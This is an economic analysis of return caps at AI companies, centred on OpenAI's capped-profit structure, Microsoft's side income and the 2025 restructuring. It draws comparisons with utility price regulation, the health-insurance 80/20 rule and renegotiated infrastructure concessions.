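A cap that grows in line with the company's valuation would stop working as a cap, because it would always be the same fraction of the company's value. If the company is worth *V*₀ when the cap is *K*₀, the cap when the company is worth *V* is *K*₀ × *V*/*V*₀. Investors might still ask for such a cap, arguing that a limit suited to a $100 billion company is too tight for a $1 trillion one.

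Suppose a cap is indexed to the company's value, and the capped claims total $275 billion when the company is worth $500 billion. The holders are then entitled to 55 percent of the company's value, whether it turns out to be $500 billion or $50 trillion, as they would be with an ordinary 55 percent shareholding. If the company was instead worth only $100 billion when the parties signed, the cap stays at 2.75 times the company's value, so it never diverts any money from the holders.

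The effect on incentives also disappears. In the earlier choice between a safe plan yielding $300 billion and an even chance of $1,000 billion or nothing, holders with a fixed $275 billion cap preferred the safe plan. Holders entitled to 55 percent of any proceeds would get $165 billion from the safe plan and an average of $275 billion from the gamble, so they would gamble, as uncapped owners would.

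A company can also influence its own valuation, especially while it is private and a few investors set the price in each funding round. Revenue or spending on computing would be slightly harder to inflate, but a cap tied to either would still rise with the company's success. Any one company would have less control over a stock index of AI companies, but the index would rise most in a boom that enriched the whole industry, when the public would have the most to gain from a cap.

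### Tying the cap to world output

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a $60 billion cap is about 0.05 percent of it. If the cap grows at the same rate as world output, its holders can never receive more than that share of a year's production. If the cap instead grows by 20 percent a year while world output grows by 5 percent, their maximum would be about 0.19 percent after ten years and would keep rising. A share of world output is a natural unit for a cap meant to stop a few investors from owning too much of the world's future wealth. The *Windfall Clause* proposal measured extreme profits in the same way.

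A cap indexed to world output differs most from one indexed to the company's value when AI succeeds on a huge scale. Suppose the company's value rises tenfold, from $500 billion to $5 trillion, while world output doubles. Under the output index, capped claims of $275 billion would grow to $550 billion, and the nonprofit's share of the company would rise from 45 to 89 percent. Under the valuation index, the nonprofit's share would stay at 45 percent.

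A small company can hardly affect world output. Even if it grew to produce a tenth of that output, it would have to double its production to raise the index, and so its investors' cap, by 10 percent. That would weaken the limit a little.

Measuring world output is a more practical difficulty, because its dollar value depends on exchange rates. If the dollar fell by 10 percent against every other currency, measured output would rise by about 8 percent without anyone producing more. Converting currencies by what they buy at home avoids most of those swings but gives a much larger total and a different growth rate. Statisticians also revise the figures for years. A contract could handle this by naming one published series, such as the International Monetary Fund's, and the date on which the parties read it.

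## The capital and the income that a cap counts

An index controls how fast each capped claim grows, but not how many claims the company creates or what their holders earn in other ways. Those depend on the *cap base*, meaning the capital that sets the size of the cap and the kinds of income that count against it. A company could keep its investors' multiple at 6x forever and still leave nothing for the nonprofit by raising more money at that multiple or by paying investors through contracts outside the cap.

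### New money ahead of the nonprofit

If OpenAI had raised another $10 billion with a 6x cap, it would have put another $60 billion of claims ahead of the nonprofit's residual. Suppose the company was going to distribute more than all the caps anyway. The nonprofit would then gain only if the new money added more than $60 billion to the payout. If the $10 billion sat in a bank, the payout would rise by $10 billion and the claims by $60 billion, so the nonprofit would lose $50 billion.

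If the payout was going to fall short of the caps, the nonprofit would get nothing with or without the new money. The older investors would bear the cost, because they would have to share the payout with the new one.

New money can also raise the chance that the company succeeds at all. Suppose that chance is 10 percent without the money, that failure pays nothing, and that existing claims total $275 billion. The last column shows the chance of success at which the nonprofit breaks even on raising $10 billion at 6x:

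| Payout if the company succeeds | Residual without the new money | Residual with it | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $25 billion | nothing | no chance is high enough |
| $400 billion | $125 billion | $65 billion | 19.2 percent |
| $1,000 billion | $725 billion | $665 billion | 10.9 percent |
| $3,000 billion | $2,725 billion | $2,665 billion | 10.2 percent |

If success would pay $1 trillion, the deal is worth making even if it raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, but if success would pay $400 billion, the deal has to nearly double that chance. OpenAI's founders expected enormous payouts, and on that assumption they were right to keep raising money.

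Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 probably passed this test, because a lack of computing power was plainly holding OpenAI back. ChatGPT was two months old, and soon after the investment Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to GeekWire.

The test gets harder to pass as the sums grow. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. A 6x cap on that round would have added $732 billion of claims, taking the total past $1 trillion and above the company's valuation. A 2x cap would have added $244 billion.

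A 2x cap would have been hard to sell to investors. Ignoring dilution, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $852 billion would reach the cap at about $1.7 trillion. By November, OpenAI was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's 2019 plan to lower the multiple in later rounds could hold down the total return allowed only if multiples fell faster than the rounds grew.

### Why a firm may want more capital than it needs

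So far the company has raised money because it needed it. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a limit on returns can itself give a firm a reason to use more capital. They considered a monopoly whose regulator lets it earn a fixed percentage on its capital. If *K* is the capital, *r* the yearly cost of raising each dollar of it, and *s* the yearly return the regulator allows, then a firm at its limit makes a profit, after paying for its capital, of

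(*s* – *r*) × *K*

Whenever *s* is larger than *r*, more capital means more profit. Suppose a utility raises money at 6 percent and may earn 9 percent. It could replace staff who cost $50 million a year with $1 billion of equipment, which costs $60 million a year to finance. This wastes $10 million a year. But the utility may now charge customers $90 million a year for the equipment, up from $50 million for the staff. Customers pay $40 million more, and $30 million of that goes to shareholders.

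American utilities probably meet the condition, since their allowed returns appear to exceed what shareholders require. Researchers long disputed whether utilities respond as Averch and Johnson predicted, and tests on power plants in the 1970s gave conflicting results. Later researchers had a better comparison because some states deregulated their power plants and others didn't. Meredith Fowlie (2010) found that deregulated plants were less likely to choose capital-intensive equipment to meet a limit on smog-forming pollution. Steve Cicala (2015) found that deregulated plants cut sulfur emissions with less capital-intensive methods and paid less for coal. Averch and Johnson's argument doesn't cover the coal result, which suggests that firms able to pass on their costs are careless about costs in general.

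A 6x return cap also makes permitted income proportional to capital. When a utility adds capital, its existing shareholders keep the extra profit, but under OpenAI's caps the extra claim belonged to whoever supplied the new money, and older investors gained nothing from it.

The bias returns if an existing investor supplies the money. An investor who is sure of reaching its cap, and sure that the nonprofit will have a large residual, would want to put in another $10 billion at a 6x cap. It would get back $60 billion even if the company had no use for the money. Only the board could prevent this, by refusing the investment.

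Microsoft's caps rose from $20 billion to $92 billion as it invested more, but OpenAI needed the money and Microsoft could have lost it all. Utilities face much less risk, because their customers can't easily leave and regulators set prices that cover their costs. The Averch-Johnson argument therefore fits AI investors poorly while payouts are uncertain, but better as payouts become nearly certain. Surplus capital at an AI company would probably go into computing power, and in Gan's model of the race between labs, more computing power used for research raises the risk of catastrophe.

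### Health insurers and the 80/20 rule

The best measurement of how firms adapt to a limit of this kind comes from American health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and spends $79 on claims must refund $1.

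The rule limits an insurer's margin but not its profit in dollars. Insurers that fell below the threshold in the individual market had been charging an average of $2,329 a year per person and spending $1,645 of that, or 71 percent, on claims. They could comply by cutting the premium to $2,056, which would leave $411 for overhead and profit, or by keeping the premium and letting claims rise to $1,863, which would leave $466.

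Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, studied which of these the insurers did. In their model, the rule is mathematically equivalent to the limit in Averch and Johnson's paper, with medical claims in place of capital. Insurers in the model also choose how hard to work at keeping claims down, for instance by bargaining with hospitals. An insurer at the threshold pays for that work and keeps none of the savings, so the model predicts that it will do less of the work and have higher claims.

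To test this, Cicala and colleagues used yearly data on 184 insurers in the individual market from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers that had averaged below the threshold in the five years up to 2010 with insurers that already complied or were exempt. After allowing for the earlier trends of the two groups, they attributed the gap that opened in 2011 to the rule. The changes at insurers that had been below the threshold, relative to the others, were:

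| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of premiums spent on claims | +6.6 points | +8.2 points | +9.4 points |
| Claims per person | +4.8 percent | +9.5 percent | +11.2 percent |
| Premiums per person | –3.6 percent | –1.0 percent | –0.8 percent |

Averaged over the three years, claims rose by 6.8 percent. None of the premium changes in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a second version of the test, which accounts for how far below the threshold each insurer started, premiums fell in 2011, but the effect had mostly faded by 2013. Among insurers selling to employers, claims rose by about 2 percent, though this estimate is imprecise.

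The government cited rebates as evidence that the rule worked, and insurers paid nearly $2.8 billion of them by the end of 2015. But an insurer stops paying rebates once it complies, even if it complies by spending more.

Other parts of the law, such as coverage for dependents up to age 26, took effect at about the same time. If they raised costs most at the insurers that had been spending least, the comparison would overstate the rule's effect. Higher claims may also have helped patients. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had very likely lowered what patients paid themselves. The study does not estimate whether people were better off overall.

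OpenAI's cap differed from this rule because it limited investors to a certain amount for each dollar they invested, so spending more on computing didn't raise what they could receive. The insurance result is relevant once investors reach their caps, because each dollar the company saves then goes to the nonprofit and investors have no reason to care about costs. AI companies also face strong competitors and would lose customers if they wasted money. The individual insurance market was highly concentrated, so insurers could spend more on claims without losing many customers to cheaper rivals.

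Still, the insurers adapted within a year, and most of the money the rule was meant to return to customers went to hospitals, doctors and patients' care. None of it needed to reach the insurers' owners. At OpenAI, however, the largest outside investor was also the main supplier, so payments to that supplier went to an investor.

### What Microsoft earned outside the cap

According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft received money from OpenAI in three ways: payments for Azure cloud services, a profit share, and a return on its investment. The profit share is probably what other accounts call the revenue share. The cap limited only the return on the investment.

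The other payments have grown very large:

| Period | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $17.2 billion | OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft |
| Year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share |
| Quarter to September 2026 | $10 billion | Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI |

The 2025 figure comes from the audited accounts that Zitron obtained. It includes $10.6 billion for research and development, which he takes to be mostly for training models, and $6 billion for serving customers. OpenAI therefore owed Microsoft more for the year's services than the $13 billion it took in from all its customers.

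The second row is from Microsoft's earnings disclosure, as quoted in Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. The third is from *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), which puts it at about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter. In those fifteen months, Microsoft recorded $34.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about two and a half times everything it had invested. The $9.5 billion that Microsoft's Michael Wetter gave at the trial must have covered an earlier period or fewer kinds of payment.

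Microsoft's profit from OpenAI is smaller than its revenue, because it spends heavily on the data centers that serve OpenAI. Across all its businesses, Microsoft's operating profit was 47 percent of revenue in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report. At that margin, the profit on $10 billion of revenue a quarter would match the original $92 billion of caps in about five years. At a 20 percent margin, which may be closer for rented computing power, it would take eleven and a half years. Microsoft could also have rented some of that capacity to other customers, so not all the profit depends on OpenAI. Even so, Amy Hood's 2019 prediction about Azure looks much stronger than it did at the trial.

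Side income weakens the cap's effect on incentives without removing it. In the earlier choice between a safe plan yielding $300 billion and a gamble on $1,000 billion, holders capped at $275 billion would accept no risk. If they also earned side income worth 20 percent of whatever the company pays out, they would take the gamble if its chance of success were above 71 percent. If the side income were worth 50 percent of the payout, a 55 percent chance would be enough.

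This calculation assumes that the side income vanishes if the gamble fails. Income from cloud sales doesn't, because OpenAI pays for computing power while it trains a model, whether or not the model ever makes money. A supplier can therefore profit from a failed gamble, as long as the customer can pay.

Microsoft's license is harder to value. It let Microsoft build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, with exclusive rights at first, although OpenAI could sell its own products too. Microsoft also received know-how and could place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. Its earnings from the products it built with OpenAI's technology appeared in its own accounts. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its AI revenue, but Zitron puts its total payments to OpenAI in 2025 at only $303 million. To count the license against a cap, someone would have to estimate how much of Microsoft's software revenue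 came from OpenAI's models.

The original agreements did limit the license in one way, by excluding technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. If extreme profits were going to come from AGI, the exclusion would have applied in the same scenarios in which the cap was supposed to matter. The October 2025 restructuring extended Microsoft's rights past AGI, to 2032, and removed the cap on its investment.

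### The revenue share and its own cap

Under the revenue share, Microsoft received 20 percent of OpenAI's sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC. Such a payment is made before any profit is distributed. In the opening example, the company paid out $100, with $60 going to its capped investor and $40 to the nonprofit. If the investor first collects $20 as a revenue share, the company has $80 left to distribute. The investor still gets its $60, for a total of $80, and the nonprofit gets $20. Once the payout exceeds the cap, the whole revenue share comes out of the nonprofit's portion. Because the payment doesn't depend on profit, it also rewards the investor for growth that loses money.

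OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms on April 27, 2026. Both companies listed the same new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, its license is non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider.

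Neither company gave the size of the cap. Two weeks later The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing a person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters (2026) could not verify the figure, though it is likely correct. No account mentions an escalator, which suggests that the cap has none but does not confirm it.

At a 20 percent share, Microsoft would reach the $38 billion cap once OpenAI had $190 billion of sales. If the count began in April 2026 and OpenAI's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $10 billion, payments would total about $37 billion by the end of 2030, so almost any growth would make the cap bind. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that OpenAI will save $97 billion through 2030, which implies about $675 billion of sales.

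This cap is much tighter than the one on Microsoft's investment ever was, because it is a fixed sum that OpenAI is on course to reach within a few years. But it benefits all of OpenAI's shareholders, not just the nonprofit. At the ownership stakes of October 2025, Microsoft's share of a $97 billion saving would be about $26 billion and the nonprofit's about $25 billion, before tax and dilution. The cap also gives OpenAI more reason to grow, since it keeps only 80 percent of each sale before reaching the cap and will keep all of it afterward.

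### Staff shares and executive pay

Employees held the largest capped claim at OpenAI. A company that keeps hiring has to keep granting shares, and each new capped grant adds a claim that is paid before the residual but brings in no cash. The cap doesn't count salaries and bonuses, because the company pays them as costs before it has a profit to distribute.

If staff came close to their caps, uncapped rivals could offer them more, and the company would have to raise their pay or lose them. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the whole staff and put the cost, including matching their pay and unvested shares, at roughly $25 billion, GeekWire reports. Because that estimate was for hiring a whole team during a crisis, it is only a rough guide to what the staff could earn elsewhere.

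Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and donation matching, which together cost about $3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 18 percent of revenue. Part of this cost may reflect how quickly Anthropic's shares rose before it went public.

Executive pay could matter more for incentives than for payouts. Suppose a chief executive has reached a $100 million cap, and the board then promises a $500 million bonus if the company's valuation passes $5 trillion. The bonus would take a negligible part of the nonprofit's residual, but it would again give the chief executive a large stake in extreme success.

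The insurance rule is stricter on this point because an insurer's salaries and bonuses have to come out of the same 20 percent as its profit, so paying executives more leaves less for shareholders. Cicala and colleagues found suggestive evidence that insurers cut administrative spending when the rule bound them, though by much less than their claims rose. A return cap that counted pay in the same way would keep the company from using salaries to get around the cap, but it would also limit what the company could offer researchers its rivals want to hire.

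## Reviews and renegotiation

Even a cap that grows slowly and counts every kind of income can fail if the people it limits can rewrite it. The fourth premise in the argument for return caps was that the terms would still hold when profits reached the cap. OpenAI's terms ended before then, while the company was still losing money.

For decades, governments have limited what utilities, toll roads and water systems may charge, and they have revised many of those limits. Some revisions tightened the terms and others loosened them, depending largely on who had the power to make the change.

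### How terms change

British regulators set a utility's price cap for a fixed period, often five years, and then set a new one at a scheduled price review. Investors know from the start when the review will come, but not what the new cap will be.

In an early reopening, the regulator revises a cap before the promised date, whether or not the company agrees. Investors who relied on the old terms lose money and put less trust in the next promise.

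In a renegotiation by consent, the parties to a contract agree to replace its terms, which they can do at any time. OpenAI's cap ended this way.

Requiring consent to contract changes normally protects the people who must consent, but a return cap mainly protects people who may have no say in the contract. In the opening example, the company pays out $100, with $60 going to its capped investor and $40 to the nonprofit. If the investor and the managers can change the contract on their own, they can remove the cap and split the nonprofit's $40 between them. Both promised to respect the cap, but neither has a reason to enforce it against the other.

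Now suppose the nonprofit has a veto. It will refuse any offer below $40, so the other two gain nothing from removing the cap unless doing so makes the company more valuable. If removing the cap attracts money that raises the payout to $120, the nonprofit could take $45 and leave $75 for the others, and everyone would be better off. OpenAI justified its restructuring on roughly these grounds.

The veto protects the nonprofit only if its directors know what the $40 is worth and care more about it than about the company's next funding round. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, so the directors who had to defend the cap were also responsible for raising the money.

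### When regulators tightened the terms

British Telecom's price cap became stricter after privatization. The government first set X at 3, so BT's prices had to fall by 3 percent a year after inflation. The regulator, Oftel, raised X to 4.5 for the four years from 1989, which Tech Monitor expected to cut BT's prices by 17 percent after inflation. X later reached 7.5, and Tech Monitor reported that it would stay there until 1997. Over four years, an X of 7.5 lowers prices by about 27 percent after inflation, compared with 11 percent for an X of 3.

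BT agreed to stricter terms because refusing could have been worse. If a company rejected a new cap, the regulator could refer the dispute to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a public body that could recommend terms for the regulator to impose. The Independent reported that BT once hinted it would rather go to the commission than accept Oftel's formula, then gave in.

Regulators also loosened BT's cap, but did so as competitors took its customers. By January 2006 BT could raise its prices in line with inflation, and the cap lapsed that July. Ofcom's *Retail Price Controls* (2006) explains that customers could by then switch to rival suppliers easily enough to keep prices down. OpenAI's argument for removing its cap was similar. Altman said the cap no longer made sense when there were many strong AI companies. OpenAI made this judgment about itself, whereas a regulator made it about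 BT after a public consultation.

Stephen Littlechild, who had proposed the BT formula, became Britain's electricity regulator and reopened a cap he had only just set. When the government privatized 12 regional electricity companies in 1990, it let them raise their distribution charges by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year more than inflation until March 1995. Analysts had expected earnings to grow by about 4 percent a year after inflation. In the first year, earnings grew by 64 percent, according to an analyst Littlechild quotes. MPs and newspapers demanded an early cut. He refused because he thought that breaking a five-year promise would make investors demand higher returns and would discredit the whole system.

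At the scheduled review in August 1994, Littlechild proposed an immediate cut of 11, 14 or 17 percent, depending on the company, followed by four years of RPI – 2. All 12 companies accepted. Their share prices jumped, and the press decided that he had been too soft. Littlechild blames a leak. In April he had sent the companies an opening position that implied immediate cuts of 24 to 40 percent. Newspapers reported some of it, so investors were relieved by the actual terms.

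That December the conglomerate Trafalgar House launched a bid for one of the companies, Northern Electric. Northern promised its shareholders a package worth £560 million to persuade them to refuse. The government had sold the whole company for about £300 million four years earlier, so Northern's customers could reasonably ask why their bills were so high.

On March 7, 1995, Littlechild announced that he would reconsider the terms. Electricity shares lost £3.5 billion within hours, according to The Independent's *Power shares gain ahead of Offer review*. The law required him to consider objections before he finalized the new terms, and a group representing large energy users had sent one. He admits he had suggested the objection to them, and calls the new information a "fig leaf". Two days before the announcement, the minister responsible, Michael Heseltine, had told him that if he didn't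 act, the government would have to consider acting itself.

Littlechild found no reason in the companies' updated figures to change his estimates of their costs. His staff instead estimated that the public might accept a cut of £1.2 billion to £1.5 billion, and looked for adjustments that would add up to it. The best justification came from the appeal of another company, Scottish Hydro-Electric, which had rejected its own new terms. In June the MMC refused to adjust the value of that company's assets for a change in the cost of capital, though Littlechild had used such an adjustment to raise the 12 companies' asset values by 50 percent.

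In July 1995 his office, OFFER, revised the terms. Its central proposal was a further one-off cut of 11 percent in 1996, with X rising from 2 to 3 after that, according to The Independent's *Still room for growth in electricities*. If a company had already cut its charges by 14 percent, they would end the period about 30 percent below their starting level after inflation, instead of 21 percent. Share prices rose again because investors had feared worse.

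Littlechild had some power to act alone and was under strong pressure to use it from people who didn't depend on the companies for money. In contrast, investors pressed OpenAI's board to remove the cap while the board was asking them for capital.

A legislature can go further and take back profits that a company has already made. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a one-off "windfall tax" on the privatized utilities. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the tax was 23 percent of the difference between a value based on each company's profits in its first years after privatization and the government's sale price. A company sold for £1 billion and valued at £3 billion under this formula would have owed £460 million. The government expected to raise £5.2 billion. A minister told Parliament that half had arrived in the first year and the other half was due in the second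 (Hansard 1998).

Chennells's *The windfall tax* points out that the government taxed the companies, not the shareholders who had made the windfall gains. Anyone who had bought at the low original price and sold before 1997 kept the profit, while later buyers paid. A return cap avoids this problem because it limits each claim from the start.

### The ratchet effect

Chennells argues that a one-off tax on past profits should not discourage effort, provided that companies believe it won't happen again. If they expect good results to bring stricter terms, they have a reason to hold back or to hide how well they could do. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, explain that it can arise when a government can't commit to leaving a contract unchanged, because firms then conceal information to protect their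 future profits.

Suppose a utility finds a way to save $100 million a year, and its regulator resets prices every five years to match the company's latest costs. If the utility makes the saving at the start of a period, its shareholders gain $500 million before the next review passes the saving on to customers. If it makes the saving in the final year, they gain only $100 million. The company would do better to wait until the regulator has set new prices using the old, higher costs, and then keep the saving for five years. If the regulator might reopen the terms early, the company can't be sure of keeping the gain even then.

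Oftel softened this effect by starting BT's new cap from its existing prices and removing the extra profit gradually. Compared with Littlechild's immediate cuts, this gives a company more reason to make savings near the end of a period, but customers wait longer for lower bills.

Investors who expected a return cap to tighten after good results would try to take their money out early, or in forms the cap doesn't count. The company might also deliberately underperform. At a utility, that would simply be wasteful, but at an AI developer it could mean slower work on the most powerful systems, which some supporters of caps would welcome. However, the company could just as easily do the work and hide its progress, which would make the risks harder for outsiders to judge.

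### A thousand concessions

The best evidence on renegotiation comes from infrastructure contracts. Under a concession, a government gives a private firm the right to run a service, such as a water system or a toll road, for a set number of years and to keep what users pay. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, studied more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between 1985 and 2000. He counted a contract as renegotiated only if its terms changed significantly in a way the contract hadn't provided for, which excludes scheduled reviews.

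| Sector | Share of concessions renegotiated |
|---|---|
| Water and sanitation | 74 percent |
| Transport | 55 percent |
| Electricity | 10 percent |
| All sectors except telecommunications | 42 percent |
| All sectors | 30 percent |

Guasch excludes telecommunications from one total because governments usually sold those companies outright. The contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but the renegotiations came an average of 2.2 years after the award.

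Operators requested 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments requested 26 percent, and the two sides jointly requested the rest. The results mostly favored the operators. Prices rose in 62 percent of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19 percent. Operators won delays to their promised investments in 69 percent and had to speed them up in 18 percent.

An operator's bargaining position improves once it has won the contract, because the rival bidders have gone and the government can't easily replace it without disrupting the service. Bidders know this in advance. Guasch warns that an auction may therefore select the firm that is best at renegotiating instead of the most efficient one. His figures fit this explanation. The parties later renegotiated 60 percent of the contracts awarded to the bidder that offered users the lowest price, compared with 11 percent of those awarded to the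 bidder that offered the government the highest fee. A firm can easily promise a low price and revise it later, but it can't easily recover a large fee it has already paid.

A company can promise a strict return cap while it needs donors, researchers and public trust, then ask for easier terms once it is hard to replace. A contractor can do something similar by bidding low to win a job and renegotiating later.

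The parties renegotiated 42 percent of contracts with price caps, but only 13 percent of those that guaranteed the operator a rate of return. Under a price cap, the operator bears the loss when its costs rise, and operators alone made 83 percent of the requests to renegotiate. They alone made 26 percent of the requests under rate-of-return contracts, because the government had already agreed to let prices follow costs.

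A water company asks for a higher price cap when it is losing money, but investors want a return cap removed when their company may earn more than the cap lets them receive. That should make a return cap easier to defend, because refusing still leaves investors with a large profit and doesn't put an essential service at risk. The defense is weaker at a company that constantly needs new capital, because new investors can refuse to provide it unless the cap is removed.

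Renegotiation was also much less common where a regulator existed: 17 percent of contracts were renegotiated, compared with 61 percent where there was none. These are simple comparisons, though, and governments that set up regulators may also have written better contracts or chosen better operators.

Guasch and colleagues (2006) tried to address this problem using 307 water and transport concessions in five countries, 162 of which had been renegotiated. They predicted each contract's terms from how common those terms were at the time in other countries and sectors, which helps separate the effect of the terms from the hidden qualities of a particular government or operator. They still found that contracts with price caps were prone to renegotiation and that having a regulator in place when the government awarded the contract helped. An experienced, independent regulator helped most where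 institutions were weak and politicians were most likely to break agreements.

Their model of renegotiations that firms initiate shows how enforcement enters. If we leave out economic shocks, the chance of renegotiation is

(1 – *ν*) × (1 – *θπ*)

where *ν* is the chance that the firm's costs turn out to be low, *π* is the chance that the government's spending on enforcement works, and *θ* measures the quality of institutions, with 1 as the best. A firm with low costs is happy with the original terms. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that costs turn out to be high and *π* is 75 percent. With the best institutions, the chance of renegotiation is 10 percent. If *θ* falls to 0.5, it rises to 25 percent, even though the government has signed the same contract and spent the same amount on enforcing it.

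Slides published by the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, give an updated and higher estimate, also from Guasch, that 68 percent of contracts in Latin America and the Caribbean were renegotiated, including 92 percent of water contracts there. The slides also list India, Portugal and South Africa as places where renegotiation is common. They put the share for American highways at 40 percent, so weak institutions can't be the whole explanation.

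Governments also broke agreements, often by cutting prices before an election. Guasch reports that this risk can add 2 to 6 percentage points to the yearly return investors require. A 6x cap is about enough for an investor who needs 20 percent a year for ten years, but one who needs 25 percent would require more than 9x. A cap that a guardian could tighten at will might therefore have to start much higher.

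### How OpenAI's cap ended

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on the 20 percent escalator in January 2023. Twenty-three months later, OpenAI announced its plan to replace the capped claims. That interval was slightly shorter than the average time to renegotiation in Guasch's data.

News that Altman wanted to end the nonprofit's control came out in September 2024 (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). OpenAI confirmed its plan on December 27, days before the first 20 percent increase was due. Hays (2024) reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would continue without its controlling role. OpenAI wrote that it needed "to raise more capital than we imagined" and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the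 nonprofit in control but still intended to remove the caps. Altman told employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

The economist Luigi Zingales disputed OpenAI's claim that the cap deterred investors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes his argument that a cap of 100 times the capital invested doesn't really limit a company's ability to raise money. That is true of the first round, but Microsoft's later caps were 6x, and an investor buying in at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars would have reached even a 6x cap at a valuation of a few trillion. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible. It is less clear that OpenAI needed to remove the cap entirely, because it could have offered new investors a higher multiple or tried a slower escalator.

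Later investors had also made the cap expensive to keep. Those in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. A larger financing led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. SoftBank still had $22.5 billion to pay, Obsolete reports. Even if missing the deadline would have cut the financing by only $10 billion, as CNBC had reported, a board that kept the cap would have given up billions of dollars within months to protect profits that might arrive in the 2030s.

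Microsoft had to agree as well. Michael Wetter, its corporate development executive, confirmed in a deposition that the veto the company had held since 2019 covered the recapitalization. Microsoft, the investor with the largest cap, could therefore block any attempt to remove its cap, but had little reason to do so.

Microsoft had a reason to bargain over the terms of its approval. The two companies signed a preliminary agreement on September 11, 2025, and gave themselves 45 days to settle the details. In the final deal, Microsoft received uncapped shares, longer-lasting rights to OpenAI's technology and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, OpenAI no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing power (OpenAI, 2025). Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

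OpenAI completed the exchange on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it and agreed not to object. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

### What the nonprofit got in exchange

At the $500 billion valuation, the Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion. If OpenAI had instead kept its caps and paid out $500 billion that day, the nonprofit would have received whatever remained after the capped claims, which had started at $275 billion. If the first 20 percent increase applied to all of those claims, they would have totaled $330 billion, leaving the nonprofit $170 billion. If it applied only to Microsoft's 2023 claim, they would have totaled $287 billion, leaving $213 billion.

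The nonprofit also held its own capped claim of about $6 billion, which raises its total a little:

| Who gets the $500 billion | Old terms, every claim raised once | Old terms, only the 2023 claim raised | Shares since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $177 billion | $219 billion | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | $110 billion | $104 billion | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | $212 billion | $177 billion | $235 billion |

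The nonprofit is $47 billion to $89 billion worse off, and the other parties share that amount. The last row includes investors who put in new money after 2023, so part of the gain was in return for new investment. Microsoft and the employees, however, had made their main contributions under the old terms.

The gap depends heavily on the size of the payout:

| Total payout | Foundation's 26 percent | Old residual, every claim raised once | Old residual, only the 2023 claim raised |
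|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $78 billion | nothing | $13 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $170 billion | $213 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $260 billion | $670 billion | $713 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $1,300 billion | $4,670 billion | $4,713 billion |

The shares protect the Foundation if OpenAI becomes a moderate success, but cost it most of the money if OpenAI becomes an enormous one, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises far enough. The warrant would narrow the gap in the lower rows, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount.

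The comparison treats the valuation as cash, but OpenAI didn't have that much cash to distribute. The bankers also disagreed on the valuation. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, put OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. A payout at Morgan Stanley's figures would have left the nonprofit no residual, while a payout at Goldman's figure would have left it $23 billion or $66 billion. The later price of $500 billion came from investors who expected ordinary shares.

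The best argument for the exchange is that investors might have paid less if the caps had stayed, or OpenAI might have raised less money and built a smaller business. If keeping the caps had reduced the payout from $500 billion to below $460 billion, the $130 billion of shares would have been worth more than the residual even with every claim raised. If only the 2023 claim had grown, the payout would have had to fall below $417 billion for the shares to be worth more.

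Newer investors would also have had capped claims ahead of the residual. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to return $26.6 billion to them if the restructuring had failed. If their claims had been capped at just 2x, the residual would have been $53 billion smaller, at $117 billion or $160 billion. Shares granted to employees since 2023 would have reduced it further.

The old terms look worse the later the money is distributed, because the residual shrinks. If OpenAI had distributed the same $500 billion in January 2031, after seven increases, the residual would have been $70 billion with only the 2023 claim growing and zero with all the claims growing.

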